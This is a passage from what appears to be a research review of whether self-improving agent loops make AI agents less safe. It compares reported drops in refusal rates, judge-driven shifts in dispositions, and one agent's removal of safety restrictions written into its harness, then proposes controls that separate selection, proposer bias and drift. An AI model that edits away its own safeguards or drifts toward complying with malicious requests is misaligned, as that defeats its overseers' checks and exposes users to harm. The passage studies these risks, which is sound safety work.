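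Selection may also not explain all of the blue mode's gain if the proposer knew the goal was safety, because a language model told to write safe scaffolds may write safer ones from the start. Running the same search with randomly chosen parents would show how much selection added. Testing the resulting scaffolds on a safety benchmark that the search never used would show whether the gain extends beyond the tests used for selection.

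### The case that loops already make agents less safe

Losses in several models, through quite different pathways, support the view that loops already degrade safety. Sampling error can't explain falls of 31 and 45 points in refusal rates. A plausible mechanism is that a coding benchmark gives no credit for refusals, so a loop puts no pressure on an agent to stay cautious and may reward edits that make it more persistent or more willing to comply.

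Some better-controlled experiments show parts of this mechanism. Charging agents for each word cut their accuracy in the simulated market, a judge's choices shifted a model's dispositions within a few rounds, and greedy acceptance gates let planted deletions remove masked safeguards. Developers also warn about the risk. Zhang and colleagues write that a loop could amplify misalignment over generations if its benchmarks leave out safety. Xu warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its harness, and recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness and reviewing the evolved code before use.

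The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which draws on 683 papers, more cautiously describes selection for usefulness as "a possible mechanism of endogenous drift" and adds that usefulness and safety need not conflict. (Drift here means a gradual loss of safety from any internal cause, not random change as in genetics.) The experiments above don't show how common such losses are without an attacker. One clear case can prove that a loss is possible, but measuring how often losses happen requires a sample of ordinary loops and tests chosen without regard to their results.

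Another reason the reports show losses rather than gains is that many of these agents started near the safe end of the scale. An agent that refuses 99.4% of malicious requests can improve by at most 0.6 percentage points, so almost any disturbance will make it look worse. The AFlow agent started at 36.3% and could have moved either way, which makes its fall more informative, but that result comes from a single run.

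The evidence is therefore strong that stored notes and self-training can make an agent less safe, but much weaker that selection on task scores can. AFlow is the only loop here that selected on task scores alone and had its safety measured before and after, and a single chance edit could have decided the result.

### What would settle each report

| Report | Main change | Cause the design supports | Missing measurement |
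|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | Lower safety scores in every model | Further training | Equal training on ordinary tasks, with repeated runs |
| Shao and colleagues, memory | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | Stored experience | Neutral notes of equal length, and notes from several runs |
| Shao and colleagues, workflow | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | Selection, proposal bias or drift | Repeated runs with random parents, and safety tests of rejected workflows |
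| Han and colleagues | Tool use fell from 57.3% to 17.2% | Stored experience | The same history without rewards |
| Das and colleagues | 32% failures against 24% in all versions tried | Stored updates, inflated by the search | Safety tests fixed in advance, and twins with irrelevant updates |
| Mao and colleagues | 13.1% harm with an attacker, 1.5% without | Skills learned from the attacker's tasks | More harmless-only runs, compared with agents that save no skills |
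| Zhang and colleagues | No safety trait measured in the main runs | None | A fixed safety test of every agent, and a neutral control that keeps the archive |
| Rosser and Foerster | 79.4% average safety gain | Selection and proposal bias together | Random parents, and an unused safety benchmark |

Comparing the Darwin Gödel Machine with a neutral control on SWE-bench would cost about $1.3 million at 2025 prices, with 29 runs per arm. Polyglot is far cheaper, at about $5 to test an agent on 60 tasks. Testing all the agents in 58 Polyglot runs would cost at most about $23,000, roughly the price of one SWE-bench run, although writing the new agents would cost extra.

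Researchers could apply a fixed safety test to the existing archive without new runs. The average difference in score between children and their parents would estimate the proposer's bias. The formula for choosing parents gives each agent's exact probability of selection, so researchers could also calculate the expected score of each next parent. The difference between that expected score and the archive's average at the time is the effect of selection, and the difference between the expected score and that of the parent actually drawn is drift. About half of the new agents never entered the archive because they could no longer edit code. Researchers should test those too, if their code still exists, because the rule that excluded them may also have selected on safety. The results would come from a single run, but they would be the first separate estimates of the proposer's bias, selection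 and drift for a loop of this kind.

Future loops could collect the same data while they run. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding safety tests to the benchmark, to check each agent before it writes the next one. But if the loop uses the safety scores to accept or reject agents, the winner's curse will tend to inflate those scores too, so the researcher still needs a separate set of safety cases that the loop doesn't select on.
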